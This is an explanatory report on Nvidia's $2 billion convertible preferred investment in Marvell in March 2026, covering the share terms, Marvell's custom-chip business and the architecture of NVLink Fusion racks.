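# Nvidia's $2 billion investment in Marvell and the NVLink Fusion partnership of March 2026

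## The two companies and the technology before March 2026

Nvidia and Marvell Technology are American semiconductor companies that sell to the same data centres. Nvidia makes most of the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Marvell makes chips that move and store data, and it also helps large cloud companies design their own AI processors, partly so that they can buy fewer from Nvidia. On 31 March 2026 Nvidia announced that it had invested $2 billion in Marvell. The two companies also announced joint work on NVLink Fusion, a programme for connecting other firms' processors to Nvidia's equipment, and on optical links and mobile networks. The investment looked strange to the trade press because Nvidia was funding one of the two dominant firms behind the chips meant to replace its own (Tom's Hardware, *Why Nvidia just poured $2 billion into AI ASIC competitor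 Marvell*, 2026).

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once. Neural networks need the same sort of arithmetic in far larger amounts, and a GPU can run almost any AI model written for it. Nvidia holds roughly 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs and AI accelerators, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's $2 billion Marvell bet is not an investment* (2026). It also sells much of the other hardware and software used with GPUs, including general-purpose processors (CPUs), network cards, switches and management software.

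A custom chip is less general-purpose than a GPU. Its designers know whose workloads it will run, so they can leave out circuits those workloads don't need and use the space and power for others. The industry calls such a chip an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), and Marvell and Nvidia call a custom AI accelerator an XPU. The best-known examples are Amazon's Trainium, Microsoft's Maia and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU).

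The buyers are mostly hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, and their most obvious motive is cost. The Next Platform's *Custom Compute Engine Biz Growing More Than Marvell Ever Hoped* describes an industry always looking for a way around the "Cadillac price" of Nvidia's processors and networking. A company that installs hundreds of thousands of chips can recover a large design cost from a modest saving on each one. Another motive is control. Google Cloud (2024) said that its constant reason for designing chips, over more than a decade, was to shape its own hardware and software systems. A hyperscaler with its own working chip can also bargain harder with Nvidia, even if it keeps buying GPUs. In a January 2026 estimate cited by Tom's Hardware, the research firm Counterpoint expected shipments of custom AI server chips to triple between 2024 and 2027.

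Few hyperscalers do the whole job without a design house. The customer decides what the chip should compute and often designs its central logic. The design house supplies the parts that every large chip needs and that take years to get right. Marvell's include circuits that send data on and off the chip at very high speed, Arm processor cores, security blocks and custom high-bandwidth memory, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report to American regulators. Its engineers fit these parts around the customer's logic, turn the result into a layout that a factory can manufacture, and plan the package that will hold the silicon. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then produces the chip, and subcontractors package and test it. Marvell owns no foundry, so it reserves capacity at other companies' plants, places firm orders up to 26 weeks before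 delivery, and sells the finished chips to the customer.

ServeTheHome, reporting on an AI event that Marvell held in April 2024, described this work as generally a higher-volume, lower-margin business. The Next Platform argues that Amazon and Microsoft pay Marvell little for the processors and make up for it by buying the surrounding parts. If that is right, Marvell's profits depend at least as much on who supplies the connections in a rack as on who designs the processor.

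### The networks between the chips

The largest AI models do not fit on one processor, so engineers split them across many. The processors must then exchange partial results constantly, and expensive chips sit idle when the links are slow. Data centres connect the processors with two kinds of network. A scale-up network uses very fast links to make the processors in one rack, or a few racks, work as a single machine. A slower scale-out network joins many such machines into a cluster.

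NVLink is Nvidia's proprietary scale-up link. It carries up to 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU and can join 72 GPUs in a rack, according to Tom's Hardware. For most of its history it worked only with Nvidia's own chips, so a hyperscaler that designed its own accelerator had to connect it some other way. In May 2025, Nvidia launched NVLink Fusion at Computex, the Taiwanese computer trade fair. The programme lets partners that Nvidia selects connect non-Nvidia processors to NVLink, provided every system contains at least one Nvidia component.

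Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink) is an open scale-up standard that competes with NVLink. It comes from a consortium that includes AMD and Marvell but not Nvidia. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia's $2 billion investment in Marvell*, UALink is meant to give data-centre operators a choice of suppliers.

Marvell had been an NVLink Fusion partner since the launch, ten months before the March 2026 deal deepened the relationship. Futurum's *Marvell Q1 FY 2026 Results Driven by Custom Silicon and Data Center*, which covers the quarter that Marvell reported in May 2025, already lists the integration of NVLink Fusion among Marvell's new offerings. Two of Marvell's competitors in custom chips, the Taiwanese firms MediaTek and Alchip, were also original partners. Samsung's foundry business, the processor designer Arm and the smaller designer SiFive joined between October 2025 and January 2026.

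### Marvell's business

By the time of the deal, AI had made Marvell mainly a supplier to data centres. In fiscal 2026, which ended on 31 January 2026, its revenue rose 42% to $8.2 billion. Data centres accounted for $6.1 billion of that, or 74%. Two years earlier their share had been 40%, and most of the rest had come from telephone carriers, office networks, carmakers and consumer-electronics firms. In August 2025 Marvell sold its automotive networking business to Infineon for $2.5 billion in cash.

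Custom AI chips were Marvell's newest large business. Matt Murphy, the company's chairman and chief executive, said on an earnings call on 5 March 2026 that custom revenue had grown from zero to $1.5 billion in a few years and had doubled in the latest one. The unit grew out of Marvell's $650 million purchase of Avera, a design group with roots in IBM and GlobalFoundries. The Next Platform quotes Murphy as saying on the same call that he had never envisioned the unit becoming so significant.

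In a 2026 filing, Marvell said optical interconnect made up roughly half of its data-centre revenue and custom silicon about a quarter. The optical business comes largely from Inphi, a maker of signal-processing chips for optical links, which Marvell agreed to buy in October 2020 for about $10 billion.

In March 2026 Marvell expected its interconnect revenue to grow by more than 50% in fiscal 2027 and its custom chip revenue by more than 20%. It expected custom revenue to at least double in fiscal 2028, and total revenue to approach $11 billion in fiscal 2027 and reach about $15 billion the year after. Murphy gave these forecasts almost four weeks before Nvidia announced its investment, so they are a useful baseline for judging what the deal added. Tom's Hardware and The Next Web both describe custom AI chips as Marvell's fastest-growing business, which fits fiscal 2026 but not the forecast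 for fiscal 2027. Given that forecast, an investor could have wanted a stake in Marvell as much for its optics as for its custom chips.

Marvell's ten largest customers, including distributors, accounted for 82% of its revenue in fiscal 2026, and one direct customer, listed only as "Customer A", accounted for 14%. In the same report, Marvell warns shareholders that large customers may start making their own chips without its help, and that most of them buy on purchase orders, which they can cancel or delay at fairly short notice.

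Marvell usually doesn't name its custom-chip customers, so most public information about them comes from the press and analysts. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon is the largest, that Marvell helps develop Amazon's Trainium series, and that Microsoft works with Marvell and others on Maia. The Next Web counts 18 active custom projects, 12 for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta and six for newer AI companies.

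Some investors believed that Alchip would take over much of Marvell's work on Amazon's Trainium chips, and this worry made Marvell's shares volatile, according to IEEE ComSoc. Dolphin Research, an investment research service, says that a good part of the work had already moved, with Amazon giving most of Trainium 3 to Alchip and leaving Marvell a mid-cycle revision of Trainium 2. It points to Marvell's expectation that custom revenue would grow by only about 20% in a year when Amazon might raise its capital spending by half. The Next Platform disagrees, saying that Marvell had not lost the contract and, judging by its forecasts, was not about to.

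On Marvell's March call, Murphy described a "lead XPU program" whose next generation was entering production, with purchase orders covering that year's entire forecast, and said that engineers were already working on the generation after. This is good evidence against a sudden loss, but it does not show how much of the customer's total volume Marvell had kept, and Murphy did not name Amazon as the customer. Dolphin Research's comparison is weak evidence because Amazon's capital spending also covers buildings, power equipment and Nvidia GPUs. Marvell most likely still had substantial work from Amazon but had to share it with Alchip. IEEE ComSoc judged that the March results did much to calm investors.

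Broadcom was Marvell's larger rival in custom AI chip design. Counterpoint expected it to hold 60% of that market in 2027, and Tom's Hardware lists Google and Meta among its clients, and OpenAI as a reported client. Broadcom backed UALink and did not join NVLink Fusion. Marvell named Broadcom, Alchip, MediaTek and Nvidia among its many direct competitors in the annual report it filed on 11 March 2026, twenty days before Nvidia announced the investment.

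### Who designs what for Google

Press accounts of the deal disagree about which Google chips Marvell works on. The Next Web reports that Google's TPUs "flow through" Marvell's design capabilities, as Trainium and Maia do. Tom's Hardware reports that Marvell works on Axion, Google's Arm-based CPU, and that Broadcom is the design partner for the TPU. Because a TPU does the work of a GPU and Axion does not, only The Next Web's account implies that Marvell was helping Google replace Nvidia's main product when Nvidia invested.

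Company filings support Tom's Hardware's account of the TPU. On 6 April 2026, two days after The Next Web's article, Broadcom disclosed a long-term agreement to develop and supply future generations of Google's TPUs, and a second agreement to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031. Marvell's agreement, dated 29 July 2026, has a different scope. It covers custom chips that "attach to the TPU ecosystem" (Marvell, 2026): storage controllers, network and memory interfaces, chips that compute close to the memory, and AI inference accelerators.

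The inference accelerators are hard to separate from TPUs, which also run finished models, but they belong to the period after the Nvidia deal. In April, the news site The Information reported that Marvell and Google were still in talks about a TPU for inference and a companion memory chip, according to *Marvell Technology To Develop Custom AI Chips To Google* (Ranasinghe, 2026). By August, Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google's TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* (2026) described Google's work as split among three suppliers, with Broadcom under contract to 2031, MediaTek working on cost-optimised TPUs and Marvell on the attached chips.

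The evidence is weaker for Marvell's involvement in Axion, which Google Cloud presents as its own custom Arm-based CPU. At the April 2024 event, Marvell described an Arm CPU for a "Customer B", and a bank analyst identified the chip as Axion. ServeTheHome reports that the Marvell team sat expressionless. The Next Platform relayed an earlier rumour that Google was working on two Arm CPUs in 2023, one of them apparently using Marvell technology, but it is unclear which became Axion. Marvell's August filing on the July agreement refers to an "expanded" partnership, which implies some earlier work for Google, and Axion is a plausible candidate. At the time of the Nvidia deal, Broadcom was the established designer of the TPU, while Marvell had a smaller role at Google that public evidence only partly confirmed.

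### Two purchases in February 2026

Marvell completed two acquisitions in the weeks before the Nvidia deal, both aimed at scale-up networks, where it had little revenue. The larger was Celestial AI, a start-up that makes optical connections for processors and switches. Tom's Hardware puts the price at $3.25 billion, while SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $2B in Marvell as part of new interconnect partnership* (2026) puts it at up to $5.5 billion. The lower figure excludes the further cash and shares that Marvell must pay if Celestial reaches certain revenue targets by fiscal 2029. When the acquisition closed on 2 February, Marvell paid about $1.3 billion in cash and issued about 24.5 million shares.

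The other was XConn Technologies, which makes switches for connecting processors and memory. The announced price was $540 million. Marvell closed the purchase on 10 February, seven weeks before it announced the partnership with Nvidia, and paid about $280 million in cash and the rest in stock. Marvell wrote in its annual report that it bought XConn partly to strengthen the team building switches for UALink, the standard that competes with NVLink. On the March call, Marvell promised samples of those switches in the second half of fiscal 2027 and volume production in fiscal 2028.

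The two closings used nearly $1.6 billion in cash, or about $1.3 billion net of the cash Celestial already held. Marvell (2026) had reported $2.6 billion in cash and $4.5 billion of debt as of the end of January.

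## The terms of the $2 billion share purchase

On 31 March 2026 Marvell created a new class of stock, Series A convertible preferred, and sold all 2,000,000 shares to Nvidia for $1,000 each in cash. The companies signed the purchase agreement and completed the sale the same day, according to Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that American companies file after significant events. The sale was a private placement, meaning Marvell did not offer the shares to the public or register them for public trading.

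Holders of convertible preferred stock can exchange it for common shares at a set price. Marvell's *Certificate of Designation of Preferences, Rights and Limitations* (2026), the legal document that created this stock, sets the initial rate at 10.8890 common shares for each preferred share. Each preferred share has a stated value of $1,000, so the initial conversion price is about $91.8355. At that rate, Nvidia could convert its 2,000,000 preferred shares into at most 21,778,000 common shares.

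### What the shares entitle Nvidia to

Nvidia's preferred shares in Marvell lack two protections that preferred stock usually has. They carry no fixed dividend, and if Marvell fails, Nvidia has no right to recover its money before common holders receive anything. Marvell pays a dividend on the preferred shares only when it pays one on the common stock, and at the same rate for each common share they would convert into.

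In a liquidation, Nvidia ranks alongside the common shareholders. If Marvell closed down with $10 billion left after paying its creditors, Nvidia would receive about $243 million, the same as any holder of 21,778,000 common shares. An investor with a standard $2 billion liquidation preference would instead receive the first $2 billion. Under the certificate, the same rule applies if another company takes over Marvell.

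The shares also have no redemption rights, so Nvidia cannot require Marvell to buy them back. If Marvell's share price fell to $50, Nvidia's $2 billion stake would be worth about $1.1 billion. The certificate adjusts the conversion ratio for stock splits and similar changes, but not when Marvell sells new shares, even at a low price. Nvidia has no pre-emptive right to buy part of each new issue to keep its percentage constant.

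The Series A shares differ from common stock mainly in their voting rights. Nvidia votes with the common holders on everything except the election of directors, with one vote for each common share its Series A shares would convert into. The certificate gives Nvidia no seat on the board. Marvell also needs the consent of a majority of the Series A shares before it can worsen their terms, so Nvidia, which bought all of them, can veto such changes.

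Nvidia does not seem to have voted at its first opportunity, the annual meeting on 25 June 2026. Shareholders elected directors, approved executive pay and the choice of auditor, and rejected a proposal for an independent chairman. Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026) on the meeting gives the same total, 710,472,745 shares, for every item. If Nvidia had voted on the items open to it, their totals should have been almost 22 million higher than the total for the director elections, in which it could not vote. Its votes could not have changed any result, because the closest, on executive pay, was decided by about 69 million votes.

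### Conversion and the antitrust condition

Nvidia can convert its shares at any time, but if the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act applies, it must first let the act's waiting period expire. The act requires companies to notify the American antitrust agencies of large acquisitions and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. For share purchases, it mainly covers stock that carries a present right to vote for directors. This probably explains why Nvidia's preferred shares lack that right, and how the companies could sign and close the deal in a day, since any antitrust filing could wait until Nvidia wanted to convert to common stock.

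The preferred shares also convert automatically into common stock just before Nvidia completes a sale of them to Marvell or to an unrelated buyer. A broker's written notice that Nvidia has placed an order to sell the underlying common shares is enough to trigger the conversion. If the shares remain unsold two business days after the conversion date, they turn back into preferred shares. Nvidia can therefore deliver common stock to a buyer without holding it for long.

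These terms give Nvidia little financial reason to convert early. It already receives the common dividend and has the same exposure to the share price, so conversion would mainly add the right to vote for directors. Keeping the preferred shares would therefore not be evidence that Nvidia has lost interest in Marvell.

Nvidia had converted none of its shares by 2 May 2026, according to Marvell's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended that day. It probably had not converted any by late August either. Converting the whole stake would have added almost 22 million common shares, but the count rose only from 874.8 million on 21 May to the 875.77 million that Google's stock page showed in late August.

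The evidence for the autumn is weaker. Marvell's results of 1 December, which TechPowerUp's *Marvell Technology Reports Q3 2027 Financial Results* reproduces, still use an earnings-per-share method that the company adopted because of the preferred stock. Nvidia most likely still held the preferred shares in early December, but the results don't prove it, because Marvell might have needed that method even if Nvidia had converted them during the quarter.

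### The size and price of the stake

Marvell's annual report lists 874.3 million common shares outstanding on 4 March 2026. Nvidia's 21,778,000 shares equal 2.5% of that number, or 2.4% of the total that would exist after conversion. This makes Nvidia a significant shareholder but leaves it far from control.

On 1 November, Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum, a maker of lasers and other optical components, entirely with stock. If the purchase is completed, Marvell's existing shareholders would own 67% of the combined company, according to Quartr's *Marvell Technology*. Nvidia's present stake would shrink to about 1.6%, not counting any Marvell shares it received for its own Lumentum shares. Because Marvell's existing shareholders would keep a majority, the merger should not count as a takeover under the certificate, and Nvidia's preferred shares would stay in place.

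Neither company explained how they arrived at the conversion price of $91.8355. Such an uneven number suggests a formula, perhaps an average of recent market prices, more than bargaining. Eight weeks earlier, Marvell had issued shares for Celestial AI that it valued at $1.93 billion, or roughly $78.66 each. Nvidia's conversion price was about 17% higher.

Almost all of any profit for Nvidia must come from a rise in Marvell's share price, because the dividend is very small. Twelve days before the deal, Marvell declared a quarterly dividend of $0.06 a share for shareholders of record on 10 April, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026) of 19 March. Nvidia bought in time to receive $1,306,680, which matches the $1.3 million that Marvell later reported for the preferred stock. At that rate, Nvidia receives about $5.2 million a year, a yield of 0.26% on its $2 billion investment.

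### The market's reaction and the value of the stake

Marvell's shares rose nearly 13% on 31 March, and Nvidia's rose 5.6%. The broad market also rose that day, so neither gain can be attributed entirely to the deal. This is especially true for Nvidia, because a 5.6% rise in a company worth trillions of dollars adds far more value than a $2 billion investment could plausibly create.

The link is stronger for Marvell, whose shares climbed after the announcement, Benzinga's *Marvell Stock Skyrockets On $2 Billion Nvidia Deal To Build 'AI Factories'* (2026) reported the same day. At the conversion price, Marvell's existing common stock was worth about $80 billion, so a 13% rise added roughly $10 billion, five times Nvidia's investment. Investors were evidently valuing something beyond the cash. They may have expected the partnership to bring new sales, or taken the purchase as a sign that Nvidia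 would treat Marvell as a partner rather than a target. The price rise alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Webull's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) Is Up 19.9% After NVIDIA's US$2 Billion Preferred Investment* (2026) later put the gain after the deal at almost 20%.

Nvidia's stake was worth $2 billion at the conversion price. If that price was close to the market price before the announcement, the first day's rise increased the stake's value to $2.2–2.3 billion. Much larger gains followed. The table shows the value of Nvidia's 21,778,000 shares at Marvell's share price on several dates in 2026.

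| Date | Marvell share price | Value of Nvidia's stake |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March, at the conversion price | $91.84 | $2.0 billion |
| 29 March to 2 May, average price of Marvell's own share buybacks | $146.58 | $3.2 billion |
| 2 July, closing price | $245.29 | $5.3 billion |
| 28 October, price implied by the Lumentum terms | about $251.56 | $5.5 billion |

The July price comes from Equibles, a site that collects company filings. The October price is derived from the Lumentum agreement, which offers 4.5 Marvell shares for each Lumentum share and values those 4.5 shares at $1,132. At that price, Nvidia's stake was worth an estimated $5.5 billion in early December, a paper gain of about $3.5 billion in eight months. The estimate is rough because the October price predates the Lumentum announcement, and each $10 change in Marvell's share price changes the stake's value by about $218 million.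 The stock was also volatile, falling almost 10% on 2 July alone and reducing the stake's value by about $580 million.

Most of the gain came well after the first reaction to the deal, while Marvell's business was growing faster than the company had forecast. Marvell's revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 plus the midpoint of its fourth-quarter forecast total about $12.2 billion, compared with the March forecast of nearly $11 billion. These results give investors a reason to pay more for the stock, but they do not show how much of the extra revenue, if any, came from working with Nvidia.

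The higher share price also reduced Marvell's reported profit. Celestial's former owners can earn further payments of up to $233 million in cash and 22.4 million shares, slightly more shares than Nvidia can obtain. The estimated cost of these payments rose from $315.8 million at the acquisition to $647.6 million on 2 May. Marvell recorded the increase as an expense, and a contract it had signed in April to offset such movements recovered only $81.1 million. The net charge is the main reason quarterly profit fell to $34.5 million from $177.9 million a year earlier.

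### How Marvell accounts for the money

Marvell records the investment as equity, not debt. The investment added $1,999.6 million to shareholders' equity after issuance costs of about $400,000. The preferred stock line on the balance sheet is blank because the shares' par value (a nominal legal value of $0.002 each) totals $4,000, too little to appear in accounts stated in millions.

Marvell treats the preferred stock as a second class of common stock when calculating earnings per share because, according to its quarterly report, the shares have no material preference over common stock and differ only in certain voting rights. It therefore counts them as if Nvidia had already converted them. The shares existed for only about five of the thirteen weeks in the quarter to 2 May, so they added 7.9 million to the average share count. They counted in full the following quarter, when the average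 was 897.4 million, according to the August results (Marvell, 2026). Reported earnings per share already reflect the dilution, and a later conversion would barely change them.

On 15 April, two weeks after the deal, Marvell borrowed $1 billion by selling ten-year notes with an interest rate of 5.3%. Older notes worth $500 million, with a rate of 1.65%, came due the same day, and Marvell repaid them during the quarter. Interest on the new notes is $53 million a year, about ten times the annual dividend on the shares Nvidia bought, although the notes raised half as much as the share sale.

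Equity may not have been the cheaper source of funds, because it gave Nvidia a permanent share of Marvell's profits and of any rise in its value. At the October price, Marvell could have raised $2 billion by issuing about 8 million shares instead of almost 22 million. But that price was not available in March, and the partnership may have helped raise it.

There is little sign that Marvell needed the money urgently. Its cash rose by $1.2 billion in the quarter, to $3.8 billion, even after the February acquisitions and $200 million in share buybacks. Without Nvidia's payment, it would still have had about $1.8 billion and an unused $1.5 billion credit line. The extra cash made it easier to plan for growth. By the end of May, Marvell had promised $870 million in deposits to secure manufacturing capacity for later years. It did not tie those deposits to Nvidia's investment, and the published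 terms let it spend the $2 billion as it chooses.

### What the companies did not disclose

The published terms cover the shares in detail but leave out the business arrangement. Marvell and Nvidia's joint press release describes the investment in one sentence (Marvell, 2026). The release gives no purchase volumes, so investors cannot calculate how much revenue Marvell should expect. It also omits licence fees, which would show what Nvidia earns when a customer connects a custom chip to NVLink.

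The companies did not say whether either had agreed to work exclusively with the other, which matters because Marvell was also developing switches for the rival UALink standard. They gave no product dates and named no customers.

Marvell has not published the purchase agreement. It attached the certificate and the press release to its March filing but not the agreement, which is also missing from the exhibits to its May report. The certificate allows the conversion ratio to be adjusted under section 5.16 of the agreement but does not describe that section, so some terms of the shares themselves are not public. Such agreements often restrict when an investor may sell or whether it may buy more, so Nvidia could have accepted undisclosed limits.

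In its March filing, Marvell did not use Item 1.01, the heading under which American companies report material agreements outside their ordinary business. It reported the share sale and the change to its charter, and supplied the press release under a heading that carries less legal liability. The companies may still have signed a commercial contract, since Marvell could have regarded one as ordinary business or as too small to report. But the filing provides no evidence of a large guaranteed order.

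The certificate's terms do not make the investment depend on sales, unlike the warrants Marvell has granted to Amazon and Google, which those customers earn by buying its products. Nvidia paid the full $2 billion on the first day, and under the published terms Marvell can keep the money even if no customer orders an NVLink Fusion chip.

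## How an NVLink Fusion system is built and who supplies each part

A customer that ordered such a chip would get a rack laid out much like Nvidia's own, with custom silicon in place of an Nvidia processor. In the two main forms of NVLink Fusion, a customer either replaces the GPUs with custom accelerators and runs them with Nvidia's CPUs, or keeps Nvidia's GPUs and replaces the CPUs. Nvidia supplies a finished piece of silicon to connect custom accelerators, which are what Marvell brings to the deal, and licenses a connection design for custom CPUs.

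### Connecting a custom accelerator

Nvidia sells accelerator designers an NVLink chiplet, a small die that goes into the same package as their chip, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces NVLink Fusion*. It does not let them build their own version of NVLink. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* reported at the launch that designers could license the port itself, but Nvidia's later technical documents describe the chiplet as the way to connect accelerators to NVLink.

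The chiplet connects to the accelerator through Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), an open standard for joining dies inside a package, and to the rest of the rack through NVLink. Nvidia's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion* (2025), slides from an August 2025 talk, shows how data get from one to the other. A request leaves the accelerator's internal network and crosses UCIe in a format close to CHI, a protocol from Arm. A circuit on the chiplet converts the request into NVLink packets, which transmitters send out of the package.

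The accelerator's designers therefore don't need to know how NVLink works internally. Nvidia points out on its technical blog that they can also keep the UCIe interface and attach something else to it in a later product. However, the chiplet takes up room in the package and uses power. Nvidia says it needs little of either, but gives no figures in its slides.

Connected accelerators can read and write each other's memory, and designers choose which parts of their chip can do so. A simpler design limits access to the direct memory access (DMA) engines, which copy blocks of data in the background, while a more ambitious one lets the processing cores fetch a value from another chip's memory much as they would from their own. The chiplet also supports atomic operations, in which a chip reads, changes and rewrites a value in one step that no other chip can interrupt. Programs need these when several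 chips update the same number.

The data leave on several links at once. Each fifth-generation NVLink link carries 400 gigabits per second in each direction, according to XPU.pub's *Nvidia Offers NVLink a la Carte* (2025), which is 50 gigabytes per second each way or 100 in total. Nvidia's B300 GPU has 18 links (heise online, 2025), which gives the 1.8 terabytes per second that Nvidia advertises. When the programme began, Marvell (2025) gave the same maximum for the chiplet, so a custom accelerator could connect as fast as an Nvidia GPU of that generation.

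### The switches and the rack

A rack of this generation holds 72 accelerators and 18 NVLink switch chips. Each switch chip has 72 ports, and each accelerator has 18 links, one to each switch chip. When an accelerator sends data to another, it splits the data across its links, and each switch chip forwards one share. Any accelerator can therefore reach any other at full speed through a single layer of switches. Without switches, each chip has to divide its links among its neighbours. Nvidia reports that even a group of four GPUs loses performance with this arrangement.

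The switches also do some arithmetic. Accelerators that share a model often need the sum of numbers spread across all of them. An NVLink switch can add the numbers as they pass through and send back only the total, so the accelerators don't have to send one another every number and each do the addition. The switch can also copy one message to many chips. Nvidia calls this feature SHARP and offers it for custom accelerators.

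The rack has 18 compute trays with four accelerators each and nine switch trays with two switch chips each. Copper cables connect the trays, and the whole rack is liquid-cooled. It follows MGX, a rack design that Nvidia shares through the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. A hyperscaler that already runs Nvidia's 72-GPU racks can use the same floor space, power and cooling for racks of its own chips.

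### How the CPU attaches

The CPU runs the operating system, prepares data and hands work to the accelerators. It connects to them through NVLink-C2C ("chip-to-chip"), which does a different job from NVLink. NVLink-C2C joins just two chips and is coherent, meaning that if one chip changes a value in memory, the other cannot keep using an old copy. Nvidia says the link has a bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second in its Grace Hopper product.

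A company that designs its own CPU can license NVLink-C2C as a block of circuitry and build it into the chip. Nvidia first offered this in 2022, three years before it introduced the NVLink Fusion name, according to ServeTheHome. The custom CPU replaces Nvidia's Grace or Vera, and the CPU and GPU can use each other's memory, so a GPU that runs out of its own memory can use the CPU's. Such a system needs no NVLink chiplet, because the GPUs already have NVLink ports and the CPU does not connect to the switches. Wccftech's *NVIDIA & Arm Partner To Bring NVLink Fusion Support On Neoverse Platforms* describes how Arm made its server CPU designs compatible, which reduces the work for companies that base their CPUs on them.

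Designers of a system with custom accelerators can connect them to the CPU through NVLink-C2C or fall back on PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection inside servers. The details changed after the launch. CRN Asia's *Nvidia reveals offering to build semi-custom AI systems with hyperscalers* (2025) quotes Dion Harris, an Nvidia director, as saying that the chiplet would connect to both the switches and the Grace CPU. The slides from three months later show NVLink-C2C as a separate block for designers to integrate. Nvidia's *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory* says NVLink-C2C is up to six times as energy-efficient as PCIe.

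At the launch, Nvidia let customers replace the CPU or the GPU but not both. ServeTheHome judged that this was a licensing restriction with no technical basis, and Harris called the two configurations "a starting point". By August 2025 Nvidia was also offering systems with both a custom CPU and a custom accelerator, according to mashdigi's *NVIDIA explains that NVLink Fusion is not limited to NVIDIA products*. Amazon plans to build such racks with Trainium4 accelerators and its own CPUs and network adapters. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Tapped for Future AWS Trainium4 Deployments* notes that Nvidia can still sell the chiplets and switches inside them.

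### From the rack to the cluster

In these systems, NVLink runs only within a rack. Traffic for other racks goes through a ConnectX network card to Spectrum-X switches, which use Ethernet, the standard data-centre networking technology. Storage and outside traffic go through a BlueField data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor that also takes over security work from the CPU.

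Each GPU in Nvidia's GB300 racks has 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second of this scale-out bandwidth. NVLink gives the same GPU 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, nine times as much. Engineers therefore try to keep the heaviest data exchanges inside a rack and use the slower network for work that can tolerate delays.

### Who supplies what under the deal

The joint announcement of 31 March lists Marvell as the supplier of two items and Nvidia as the supplier of the rest (Marvell, 2026). The last column of the table comes from Nvidia's August 2025 slides, which mark the rack parts that customers can replace with their own.

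| Part | Supplier in the deal | What it does | Can the customer use its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom XPU | Marvell, working with the customer | Runs the AI model | Yes, this is the purpose of the programme |
| "NVLink Fusion compatible scale-up networking" | Marvell | Not defined | Unclear |
| NVLink interconnect | Nvidia | Joins the accelerators in a rack | No alternative shown for the switch |
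| Vera CPU | Nvidia | Runs the operating system and hands out work | Yes |
| ConnectX network card | Nvidia | Connects accelerators to other racks | Yes |
| BlueField DPU | Nvidia | Handles storage, security and outside traffic | Yes |
| Spectrum-X switches | Nvidia | Carry Ethernet traffic between racks | Yes |
| "Rack-scale AI compute" | Nvidia | Not defined; probably GPU racks, the MGX rack design or both | Unclear |

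Nvidia's diagrams show that a customer can replace most of the Nvidia parts around the custom processor, and Nvidia tells adopters they can use as much or as little of the platform as they want. The exception is the NVLink switch, which is enough on its own to qualify a system under the programme's rule on Nvidia components. Tom's Hardware wrote that everything around the custom processor is Nvidia's, which is true of the parts listed in the announcement. That list is in effect the full range that Marvell and Nvidia offer, and a hyperscaler with its own CPUs and network cards would buy less of it than a start-up would.

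The AI chip start-up d-Matrix is a very different customer from Amazon. Nvidia announced in 2026 that d-Matrix would connect its next accelerator, Raptor, through NVLink Fusion and also planned to use Nvidia's Vera CPUs, ConnectX cards, BlueField DPUs and Spectrum-X switches.

The announcement does not specify who combines the accelerator and the NVLink chiplet in one package. Marvell probably would, since it already plans the packages for its customers' custom chips.

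In August 2026, Nvidia extended its share of the design into the accelerator's package by adding NVHBM. This is a version of high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory beside an AI processor) with a base layer and memory controller that Nvidia designs. Nvidia claims up to 30% more bandwidth per stack than the standard product and up to 15% lower memory power. Amazon's chip division is the first partner to work on it. NVHBM is optional, but it overlaps with the custom high-bandwidth memory that Marvell offers the same customers, so the division of work between the two companies was already changing five months after the deal.

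### What Marvell's networking contribution could be

Neither company has explained what "NVLink Fusion compatible scale-up networking" means. The phrase could cover circuits inside the accelerator, optical links between accelerators, or switches.

Marvell already supplies circuits for high-speed connections in custom chips, and an accelerator needs some of these to reach Nvidia's chiplet. But they are parts of the XPU, which the 2026 announcement lists separately, so it would be odd to call them networking.

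Optical links fit the wording better. Marvell's purchase of Celestial AI gave it an optical chiplet that carries 16 terabits (2 terabytes) per second between accelerators in the same rack or different racks, according to Converge Digest. IEEE ComSoc sees the Nvidia deal as a possible route to market for Celestial's products. In the announcement, Murphy listed Marvell's contributions as analogue circuits, optical signal processing, silicon photonics and custom silicon, and did not mention switches. At Marvell's keynote at the 2026 Computex fair, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advised customers to scale up with copper as far as they can and then continue with optics, according to ServeTheHome's *Marvell Computex 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (2026). However, Marvell did not expect revenue from Celestial until the second half of fiscal 2028, so it would have little to sell in this category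 at first.

The least likely reading of the deal is that Marvell will make an NVLink switch. Marvell announced two switch products two weeks before the deal, but they use PCIe and the related CXL standard, and Futurum Group's *Marvell's XConn Buy Yields a Two-Pronged Open Fabric Play Against NVLink* (2026) presents them as steps towards UALink. Under the deal, Nvidia supplies the NVLink interconnect, and it has not described any way for a partner to make its own NVLink switch.

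Astera Labs, which sells chips that carry signals between processors, launched custom connectivity products for NVLink Fusion in December 2025 but does not make the switch. Marvell could play a similar role and also supply optics. Until the companies name a product, investors cannot tell whether Marvell would earn networking revenue on every NVLink Fusion rack that contains its accelerators or only on those that need longer links.

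### The bandwidth of a rack

Nvidia's bandwidth figures add both directions together. In a fifth-generation NVLink rack, 72 accelerators at 1.8 terabytes per second each provide a total of 129.6 terabytes per second, which Nvidia rounds to 130. The rack's 18 switch chips, at 7.2 terabytes per second each, have the same total bandwidth. The rack total in one direction is half that, about 65 terabytes per second.

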